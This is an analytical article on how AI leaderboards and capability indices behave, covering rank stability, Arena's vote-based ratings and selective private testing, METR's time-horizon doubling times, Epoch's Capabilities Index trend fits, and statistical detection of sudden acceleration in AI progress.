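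One of their main conclusions is that live rankings contradict fixed benchmarks, on which Chronos-2 comes first. They used the June order to support this, but their latest CRPS ranking also has Chronos-2 first.

### Rank correlation, and a benchmark that hardly moved

The usual measure of how much a ranking has changed is Spearman's rank correlation. For n systems, it is:

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here d is the number of places each system has moved. Identical orders give 1, and exactly opposite orders give −1. The table shows results for five systems that start in the order A, B, C, D, E.

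| New order | Places moved by A, B, C, D, E | Σd² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| B, A, C, E, D | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B, C, D, E, A | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 0 |

Squaring the moves makes one long fall count for much more than several short ones. The formula also weights every position equally, so a swap between first and second place counts the same as one between fourth and fifth.

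Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, measured how much a ranking of forecasting models changes when a benchmark gets a new set of questions. They take real data from an existing benchmark and exaggerate a feature already in it, for example by multiplying the slope of a series with a clear upward trend by a random number between 1.25 and 3. Repeating the process with new random choices produces a new version of the benchmark. They made ten versions of each of three test sets, which differ in how far ahead the models must forecast.

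On the set with the shortest forecasts, the average rank correlation between two versions was 0.987. On the other two sets, the models' order never changed. Scores also varied little, with the standard deviation of a model's forecast error less than 0.6% of its average across all three sets.

The leader can change even when the average correlation between versions is 0.987. TimesFM 3.0 and Toto 2.0 had the same average error on the short set, 1.29 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Suppose the ranking of seven models was the same in all ten versions, except that these two swapped places in two of them. Of the 45 pairs of versions, 16 would disagree, each with a correlation of 0.964, and the average across all pairs would be 0.987.

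The weekly changes in LiveHouse-TS are therefore compatible with this result, partly because a rank correlation can stay high when a few models trade places. If the top four of twelve models reversed their order and the other eight stayed put, the correlation would still be 0.93. A publisher that wants to know whether its leader is secure should report how often the leader changes rather than rely on a high correlation.

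The two studies also vary different things. Zhang and colleagues changed the random exaggerations but kept the same source data, using up to 512 stretches of data for each feature in each part of the benchmark. Their result shows that this procedure adds little noise. LiveHouse-TS used new real-world data every week, from far fewer sources. A benchmark's ranking can be very stable when its publisher regenerates the questions and still change when real-world conditions change.

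### How many comparisons a ranking needs

A leaderboard that generates its own questions can keep testing until the ranking stabilizes. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve models that make images from written descriptions. In each round, two models produce images for the same 15 new descriptions, and automatic judges choose the better image or call a tie. Separate leaderboards rank the models on how well their images match the description, on technical quality and on beauty.

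The order was largely stable after 250 rounds, which took about 48 hours for each leaderboard. By then, each model had taken part in about 42 rounds on average. Later changes mostly involved models with similar ratings.

Wang and colleagues added two of the twelve models late to see how quickly their ratings would stabilize. A new model's rating typically settled within about 30 rounds, or 450 images, which takes about six hours at the pace of the main test. The system always schedules the model with the fewest comparisons first, so a new model initially appears in nearly every round.

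A new model can rise on the leaderboard even if judges don't rate it any higher, because the leaderboard ranks models by a cautious score, the estimated rating minus three times its uncertainty. For matching descriptions, the late entrant FLUX.2-klein-4B had an estimated rating of 1,369 and an uncertainty of 56, so its score was 1,201. If more rounds reduced the uncertainty to 35 and left the estimate unchanged, its score would rise to 1,264. Someone who saw only the score could mistake that 63-point rise for an improvement in the model.

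A stable order can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues simulated leaderboards with a known true order and calculated its rank correlation with the estimated order.

| Simulated conditions | 500 rounds | 1,500 rounds | 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Judges make more errors | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Related questions share the same distortions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

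In the last row, six times as many rounds made no difference because the errors were shared. More rounds would not correct a judge with a consistent bias either. People checked 450 of the real comparisons and gave exactly the same verdict as the automatic judges in 81% of them.

In the simulations, the method found a strong newcomer in about six batches of comparisons, while K-Sort Arena, an older method, took 26 or 27. But after 3,000 rounds, K-Sort Arena ranked models more accurately in four of the six simulated settings. A rating that moves a lot after each result places new models sooner, but noise keeps moving it after the order should have settled.

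### How votes become ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, gets its comparisons from the public. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer or a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out that simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face weaker opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a rating R and predicts:

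chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model should beat an equally rated opponent 50% of the time, one rated 100 points lower 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points lower 76% of the time. Arena finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so it can compare two models that have never been matched directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C 76% of the time. As with the ECI, each update refits all the ratings, so a model's rating can change when people vote on its opponents.

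Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives no fixed schedule for recalculating the ratings. It has entries for 19 of the first 26 days of October 2026, but they cover many separate leaderboards. Arena added models to the main one, the Text Arena, on five of those days. On 22 November, the Text Arena listed 427 models, rated from 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. Under the rating formula, that lead means users would prefer Carbon to Argon 51% of the time.

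Arena also publishes a rank spread for each model, from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. It defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The table shows some ranks from another snapshot of the leaderboard.

| Place | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
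| 3 | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3 to 11 |
| 9 | 1,497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4 to 20 |

The sixth model's interval ends at 1,506. Only the top two models have intervals entirely above that, so its best possible rank is third. Even though checking for overlap is a strict test, a move from ninth to seventh in a week would mean very little.

The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes. In another of Arena's rankings, a model with only 605 votes had an interval of ±25 points. With 1,000 votes, the interval would be about ±20. The top ten in the table's snapshot lie within 29 points of each other, so a new model near the top could first appear almost anywhere in the top ten.

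Once an established model has 84,000 votes, another thousand hardly move its rating, even if users' requests have changed. Frequent updates therefore mostly help to rank new models.

Arena's decisions about which votes to count can also move ratings. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. The requests in these chats were longer, harder and more often about coding. Arena found that users favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. It corrected for both biases and warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind.

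Counting ties also affects Arena's scores. In a version of the ranking without them, the top six models score 19 to 25 points higher and stay in the same order. The gap between first and sixth place grows from 23 points to 28, so progress measured in Arena points would look about a fifth faster.

### Private testing and the "Leaderboard Illusion"

A developer can also influence its rating by choosing which model's score to publish. Singh and colleagues studied Arena records from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that Arena let developers test several unreleased versions anonymously, then publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 such versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

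A developer who tests many versions of a model on Arena and publishes only the best score gets a higher score for two reasons. The best score is partly luck. The versions may also differ in ways that matter to voters, in which case the developer has found the one they like best.

To show the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. If the published intervals are at the 95% level, a gap as large as the first would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and one as large as the second only about 3% of the time. The second gap probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

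Singh and colleagues also simulated the choice among many versions, but they describe the result inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 from testing 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, an amount the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said fresh votes would reduce it to zero.

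LMArena's estimate is reasonable if luck is the only effect considered. At the interval widths in the table above, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would be rated about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would be rated about 21 points too high, enough to move the sixth model in the table ahead of the third.

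The simulation by Singh and colleagues also let the versions differ in quality, and fresh votes do not remove the part of the gain that comes from those differences. LMArena considers that part legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that voters prefer may not be better at other work, and users may not get that version. After the Llama 4 release, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it tested was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version separately.

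LMArena also replied that the intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was within the expected noise. That is correct, but a developer that can pick the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from that noise.

### What Arena has changed since

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before its release. The mark stays until enough people have voted on the released model. Under LMArena's earlier policy, a similar mark applied only when more than ten models had been tested in parallel. Arena now keeps a public list of models it has retired from comparisons. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had effectively disappeared from comparisons, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

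They also asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Arena has not made either change. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test as many versions as its system has capacity for. Developers get the results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score.

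Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, though it says the number is typically higher. It previously tested a public model until the model had 3,000 votes, or until its confidence interval was narrow enough to separate it from the models ranked next to it. A model's first score can therefore be less precise than before.

How well the preliminary mark works depends on whether Arena keeps counting the old votes. Suppose a developer's chosen version gained 21 points by luck from its first 1,000 votes. After 2,000 fresh votes, the excess would fall to about 7 points if Arena averaged all the votes together, and to zero on average if it used only the fresh ones. The policy does not specify which votes Arena counts or how many fresh votes are enough. Arena has sometimes discarded earlier votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from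 votes cast since the start of that month. A new model's rating may therefore drop in the weeks after its release simply because luck inflated its initial rating.

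## What multi-year series show about the pace of progress

Over a few weeks, luck and changes of method can move a system's score as much as real progress does, but over several years progress has a much larger effect than either. The two longest series, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have both risen faster since 2024. The estimated speedup depends on where the analyst starts the trend and which curve they fit to it.

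### METR's doubling time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) estimated that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's November 2026 update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the earlier rate and tenfold at the newer one.

That comparison exaggerates the change, because the seven-month figure describes a trend that began in 2019. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. The new figure of about 110 days lies between the last two. It confirms that progress has been faster in recent years than over the whole period since 2019, but it isn't evidence of a further speedup in 2026. Confusion over start dates is common. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, which matches the trend since 2023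 rather than the seven months METR first announced.

METR has only estimates of how long people would need for the longer tasks in the new set. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They add a second index, MCI, so METR no longer relies on the time horizon alone.

The update also covers work that a program cannot mark. In one task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. This shows that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, but one round of testing cannot show whether their judgement is also improving more slowly.

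An independent check suggests that METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times, including for tasks that few people attempted and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

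A correction that lengthens every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Even if the correction lengthened the oldest system's horizon by 28% and the newest system's by 47%, it would add only 0.2 of a doubling, or about 2% of the growth in a series with ten doublings.

An error that grows with task length would distort the measured pace more. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Suppose the people METR timed on long tasks were twice as fast as those it timed on short ones. A task listed at 16 hours would take the slower group 32, so the newest systems' horizons would be too short by one doubling, while the oldest systems' would be correct. A series that appears to contain ten doublings would contain eleven, and the true doubling time would be 9% shorter than measured. METR would have to release more data on who was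 timed on which tasks before anyone could test this.

### Epoch's two estimates

Epoch has estimated the change of pace on the ECI twice. Epoch AI's first estimate used 149 systems released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It fitted a line with one bend:

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

Here t is the date and k is the date of the bend. The frontier rises by b points a year before the bend and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for k and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The rate was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

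Epoch AI's later estimate uses data from September 2026 and draws separate trend lines through the record-holders among non-reasoning models and among reasoning models. Epoch gives the rates as 6 and 14 points a year, respectively, though its published trend lines allow them to be calculated to one more digit.

| | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered by the lines | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
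| Record-holders | 17 | 10 non-reasoning, 13 reasoning |
| Shape | One line with a bend | Two separate lines |
| Slower rate (points a year) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Faster rate (points a year) | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 2.2 |
| Date of the change | 8 April 2024 | September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out |

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI had to check that the improvement justified the extra complexity. It used AIC and BIC, two standard measures that fall as the fit improves and rise with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. If the two shapes were considered equally likely beforehand, the BIC figures make the bend almost six times as likely as the straight line. That is fairly good evidence from 17 data points, though far from overwhelming. When Epoch resampled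 the record-holders 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

The size of the change was much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, so the later ratio of 2.2 is consistent with the first estimate.

The first estimate's 90% interval for the bend ended on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September. The main reason for this mismatch is that a line with a bend cannot jump. On the release date, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. A continuous line has to steepen before such a jump to reach the higher level in time. The two lines meet in early February 2024 when extended backwards, about seven months before the first reasoning model. A bend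 in April is therefore roughly what we would expect if the frontier had jumped in September. The interval did not reflect this possibility because it covered only uncertainty about the bend's date, not about whether a bend was the right shape.

A misdated score may have contributed a little. The first dataset had one entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. The later dataset has two, 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for the September version, so the first dataset probably paired the September version's score with the May version's date. Replacing the doubtful entry among the records with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, moves the best date for the bend later by only a few weeks.

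The slower rate changed mainly because the second series starts later. In the first dataset, the frontier rose from 109.0 in December 2021 (Google's GLaM) to 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), which is over 13 points a year. It then rose by less than one point in the year to February 2024. The rate of 8.3 averages the rapid climb and the near standstill, while the second series begins with GPT-4 and leaves out the climb. Epoch AI says that its conclusions do not change substantially without the systems from before 2023, and the scores of those systems are very uncertain (GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116). Still, the rate of 6 points a year covers only two particular years and is not a reliable guide to the normal pace of AI before reasoning models.

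Progress among non-reasoning models also sped up during those two years. In the September data, their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5. Part of the acceleration may therefore have come before reasoning models, or from something else that developers changed in 2024. Alternatively, GPT-4's score may be too high. Its interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version that OpenAI released three months later scored only 121.9. If GPT-4's true score were 122, the record would have risen by about 4.5 points in the first year, and much of the apparent acceleration among non-reasoning models would disappear.

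Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's series and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Together, the two series are good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but the changes they show are six months apart, so they don't reliably identify the month.

### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch's first analysis compared a bend only with a straight line, and progress might instead have sped up smoothly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested this on four metrics:

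- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on which a constant doubling time is a straight line;
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from answers to individual questions in several benchmarks, including FrontierMath;
- a similar index built from results on the second version of WeirdML.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. In the table, y is the score, t is the time since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

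| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | a + bt, fitted separately to each type of model | May differ between the types, with a jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line, or one with a break if BIC favours it | May change once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
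| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. The procedure, called expanding-window cross-validation, imitates a forecaster who learns about new systems as they come out:

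1. Take only the data up to an early date, which for the ECI was June 2024.
2. Fit all eight curves to those data.
3. Compare each curve's predictions with the scores of later systems.
4. Add the next observation and repeat.

Epoch measured error as the root mean square, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. If a curve misses three scores by 1, 2 and 4 points, its error is √((1 + 4 + 16)/3), or 2.6 points. Epoch calculated errors for the next observation and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance, because a shorter period would hardly test a forecast and a longer one would leave too few data.

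With so few systems, one unusual release could determine which curve ranks first. Epoch therefore left out each observation in turn (or, for daily data, each block covering a tenth of the series) and ranked the curves again. It counted a curve among the best if that curve ranked above the overall top curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

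The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress from 2023 onward accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Across the three, fitting separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

The reasoning split's low error shows that two lines describe the period well, but the comparison is unfair because the split relies on hindsight. Someone making forecasts in June 2024 could not have known that a new type of model would appear in September and need its own line.

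In its March 2025 paper, METR compared curves for systems released since 2019 and found that an exponential, meaning a constant doubling time, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Epoch repeated the comparison on METR's series with data that started in 2023 and included another year, and found that a constant doubling time no longer fitted best.

Several of the curves that bend upwards did about as well as the split on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Six months is too short to tell the curves apart. If one forecaster expects a steady 14 points a year and another expects a rate that starts at 14 points a year and rises by 7 each year, their forecasts differ by 0.9 points after six months, well within the error of a single ECI score, and by 14 points after two years. The study is much stronger evidence that progress accelerated than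 for any forecast several years ahead.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. One explanation is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but Epoch notes that this training has not focused on such restricted conditions. The other explanation is a shortage of data. The series covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily go unnoticed.

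The other three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check. Because all three metrics share the same focus, their agreement provides little evidence about progress on such work.

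### When more releases look like faster progress

Developers now release strong models much more often than in 2023, which can make progress look faster even if developers' ability to build better systems improves at a constant rate.

Suppose the score of the best system that developers could release starts at 100 and rises by one point every month. For two years they release a system every six months, and in the third year they release one every month. An analyst records the best score among released systems each day. In the first year that score is 100 for six months and 106 for the next six, so it averages 103. The table gives the averages for all three years and compares them with a line drawn from each release to the next.

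| Year | Releases | Average of the best available score | Average of the interpolated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 103 | 106 |
| 2 | 2 | 115 | 118 |
| 3 | 12 | 129.5 | 130 |

The best available score rises by 12 points from the first year to the second and by 14.5 from the second to the third. The underlying pace of progress is the same, and the second gain is 21% larger only because releases became more frequent. With six months between releases, the best published score is on average three points below what developers could have released, compared with half a point when releases are monthly. Narrowing that gap adds 2.5 points only once, so the gain would return to 12 if monthly releases continued for a fourth year.

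Interpolation removes the effect by filling in the days between two releases with a steady rise. In the example, it recovers the true line exactly, and the average rises by 12 points each year.

Epoch AI prepared each metric in four ways to see whether such choices mattered:

| Preparation | What each data point is |
|---|---|
| Record on release | A model that beat all earlier ones |
| Named releases | A main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
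| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day |
| Daily interpolated | A point on the line between one record and the next, for each day |

The first two give one data point per model, so years with more releases count for more. In the example above, 12 of the 16 releases are in the third year, so a curve that fits that year well can win the comparison even if it fits the other two years poorly. Epoch therefore scored these versions twice, once with equal weight for each release and once with equal weight for each day. Using named releases also reduces the luck involved in setting a record, because a disappointing flagship model stays in the data.

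Epoch's main conclusions held for all four, so the release schedule does not explain the acceleration, although it may add to it in the series of daily maximums.

Interpolation is a good way to estimate a rate over several years, but it tends to put the start of an acceleration too early. If a new training method produces a sudden five-point jump, the interpolated series spreads those points over the weeks or months before the release, when nobody could use the improved system.

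### Whether the latest records are above the trend

Epoch AI has extended its trend line for reasoning models to 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval for the next record-holder. To calculate the interval, it refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and then allowed for the usual scatter of models around the line, which makes the interval wider than the uncertainty about the trend alone.

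In the summer of 2026 the frontier fell behind this projection. By 1 September the line had reached 165.2, but the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about two points below the line. Someone who checked the index then might have concluded that progress was slowing.

The next records reversed that impression. According to reposts of Epoch's later figures, Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, up from a previous high of 169. Epoch had projected 167.9 for that date, with an interval from 164.4 to 173.9. The previous high falls within that interval, and Fable 5.2 is at its upper edge, about five months ahead of the projection.

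One score at the edge of a 90% interval is weak evidence of a new trend, since about one record in twenty should exceed the upper limit even if the trend hasn't changed. The November score also comes from a later vintage than the projection. Refits between June and September raised the leading systems' scores by one or two points. If refits since then have had a similar effect, adjusting for it would put Fable 5.2 well inside the interval.

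Measuring from one record score to another gives a faster rate. The frontier rose 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, or about 27 points a year. But this period starts just before a quiet summer and ends on an unusually high score. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic also found that progress was roughly twice as fast after October 2025 as before. Fable 5.2 is an Anthropic model too, so its score does not show that other developers have sped up.

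Refitting the whole series in one vintage would answer part of the question. If the next two or three records were also well above the old trend line, a steady 14 points a year would no longer describe the frontier.

### Whether a slope means anything

All these comparisons assume that one point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI meets this condition. A claim that AI is "improving exponentially" or that a model was "a big leap" requires an interval scale, on which each extra unit always means the same improvement, just as one degree Celsius is always the same rise in temperature. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the way testers construct the scale determines the size of the steps.

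A scale can rank systems correctly and still misrepresent the pace of progress. Suppose the best scores in three successive years are 120, 126 and 140. The gains are 6 and 14 points, so the pace appears to have more than doubled. But if each point above 126 represents only 43% as much improvement as a point below it, correcting for the difference gives scores of about 120, 126 and 132, which keep the same order but show steady progress.

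Epoch answers that a slope has no meaning by itself and that only relative changes in slope are informative. This resolves the problem of arbitrary units, because they cancel in a ratio of two slopes. It does not resolve Lewis's objection about a scale that stretches in some places and not in others. To address that objection, Epoch needs its stronger claim that a ten-point step is in theory equally impressive anywhere on the index.

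Equal steps on the ECI have a definite meaning under its formula, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about eight, whether the system starts at 140 or 160. The disagreement is about whether multiplying the odds by the same factor always reflects the same gain in ability. Lewis argues that a student whose chance of beating someone on a mathematics test goes from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has taken two equal steps on such a scale, but has not necessarily gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time.

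Epoch's frontier data cannot show whether progress really accelerated or whether points above 137 are simply easier to gain than points below it. Either would produce the same pattern, because the two types of model occupy different parts of the scale. In the September data, the non-reasoning records run from 126 to 138 and the reasoning records from 137 to 162.

METR's series helps somewhat because it is measured in minutes of human work. Lewis doubts that it is independent support and suggests that a shared measurement flaw could explain why both series sped up in 2024. Developers and testers choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so the tests are not a neutral sample of what AI might do.

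In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that METR's scale is uneven too, but in a way that supports the acceleration. He used METR's results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. METR's method assumes a straight-line relationship, in which each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

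GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 or 5 minutes in March 2023, depending on the task set, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 minutes on METR's original tasks. If Fithian's curve is right, the doublings in that period required less improvement than the later ones, from 30 minutes to many hours, which came faster. METR's doubling times would therefore understate how much progress sped up after 2024.

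Epoch built the WeirdML index with nearly the same formula as the mathematics index, but only the mathematics index showed an acceleration, so the formula alone does not produce one. The choice of tests could still explain the acceleration, and no calculation on existing scores can show how the slopes would look with different benchmarks.

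## Using frequent scores to detect sudden acceleration

A change of pace is easier to find in several years of past scores than to recognise as it happens. Early recognition would matter most if AI systems began to do much of the work of developing their successors, because each generation could then arrive sooner than the last. The best evidence on how soon scores would reveal such a change comes from a simulation by Ho and colleagues and from Anthropic's tracking of its own models since April 2026.

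### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues invented AI systems with known capabilities and checked whether their method, the basis of the ECI, would notice a faster pace of progress. In a typical run, 600 systems appeared at random dates over ten years. Their capabilities followed a straight line that became N times steeper at a chosen date b:

before the break: capability = C₀ + rt + noise

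after the break: capability = C₀ + rb + Nr(t − b)

Here t is time, C₀ is the starting level and r is the original rate of progress. The difficulty of the 30 benchmarks also rose at the rate r, but its rise never accelerated. Ho and colleagues scored each system on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimated the capabilities from those scores alone, as they would with real systems.

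The second formula, as printed, has no noise term. This may be a mistake, but if the simulation followed it, a break would be easier to detect than in real data.

The detector fits a line with one bend to the frontier systems and estimates the date of the bend from the data. It then calculates the slope ratio (the rate after the bend divided by the rate before it) and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

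Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. When every system accelerated, the alarm came 27% sooner than when only a quarter of them did.

The detector also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there were a 10% chance that the pace had doubled, then even a detector that caught every doubling would be right in only 23% of its alarms at the average false-alarm rate, and 44% at the lowest. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide when to investigate further, not as proof of acceleration.

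A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. On real scores, the method found a slope ratio of 1.95, with the bend in April 2024. That was just below the threshold of 2, so the detector would not have flagged an acceleration that later analyses support.

### How much more scoring would help

Ho and colleagues planned simulations with 40 to 120 systems a year, but their main results compare noise levels and types of acceleration, not numbers of systems. For a simple calculation, suppose an analyst knows that the frontier has been rising by 14 ECI points a year, and the pace then doubles. Assume also that each new frontier system's score has an independent standard error of 1.95 points. The table shows roughly how long a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

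| One new frontier system every | Time needed | Systems scored by then |
|---|---|---|
| 57 days | 3.7 months | 2 |
| 23 days | 3.0 months | 4 |
| 13 days | 2.6 months | 6 |
| 6 days | 2.1 months | 10 |

The first row is close to the actual pace, since reasoning models have set a new ECI record every 53 days on average. About nine times as many frontier systems would cut the detection delay by less than half. The gain is small because a doubled pace adds only slightly more than one extra point a month, so the first scores after the acceleration hardly differ from the old trend. In practice, detection would take longer, because nobody knows the old trend exactly or when to start looking.

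When there are many systems, the delay in detecting an acceleration is proportional to (σ²/n)^(1/3), where σ is the error in each score and n is the number of systems per year. An eightfold increase in σ should make detection take four times as long, which is almost exactly what Ho and colleagues found. Reducing the error helps more than adding systems, because halving σ shortens the delay as much as quadrupling n.

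By the same reasoning, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a doubling. In the simulations it took only slightly less time, which surprised Ho and colleagues. One possible explanation is that noise often pushed the ratio over the threshold soon after the break, whatever the true acceleration. That would also fit the high rate of false alarms.

### Anthropic's internal index

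Anthropic began to use a similar test in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes an internal version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

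Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic uses the AECI mainly to rule this out, because AI cannot have doubled the pace of progress if the overall pace has not increased. A steady pace is weaker evidence that AI contributes little, since its help could be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as slower growth in computing power.

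The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the AECI to all the models and benchmarks together.
2. Take the best-scoring setting of each Anthropic model, and keep only models that beat the company's previous record.
3. Choose one of the three models before the newest as the breakpoint.
4. Fit a two-piece line that changes slope there, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after it, a slope ratio of 1.86. Moving the breakpoint to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, changed the rates for the same scores to 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

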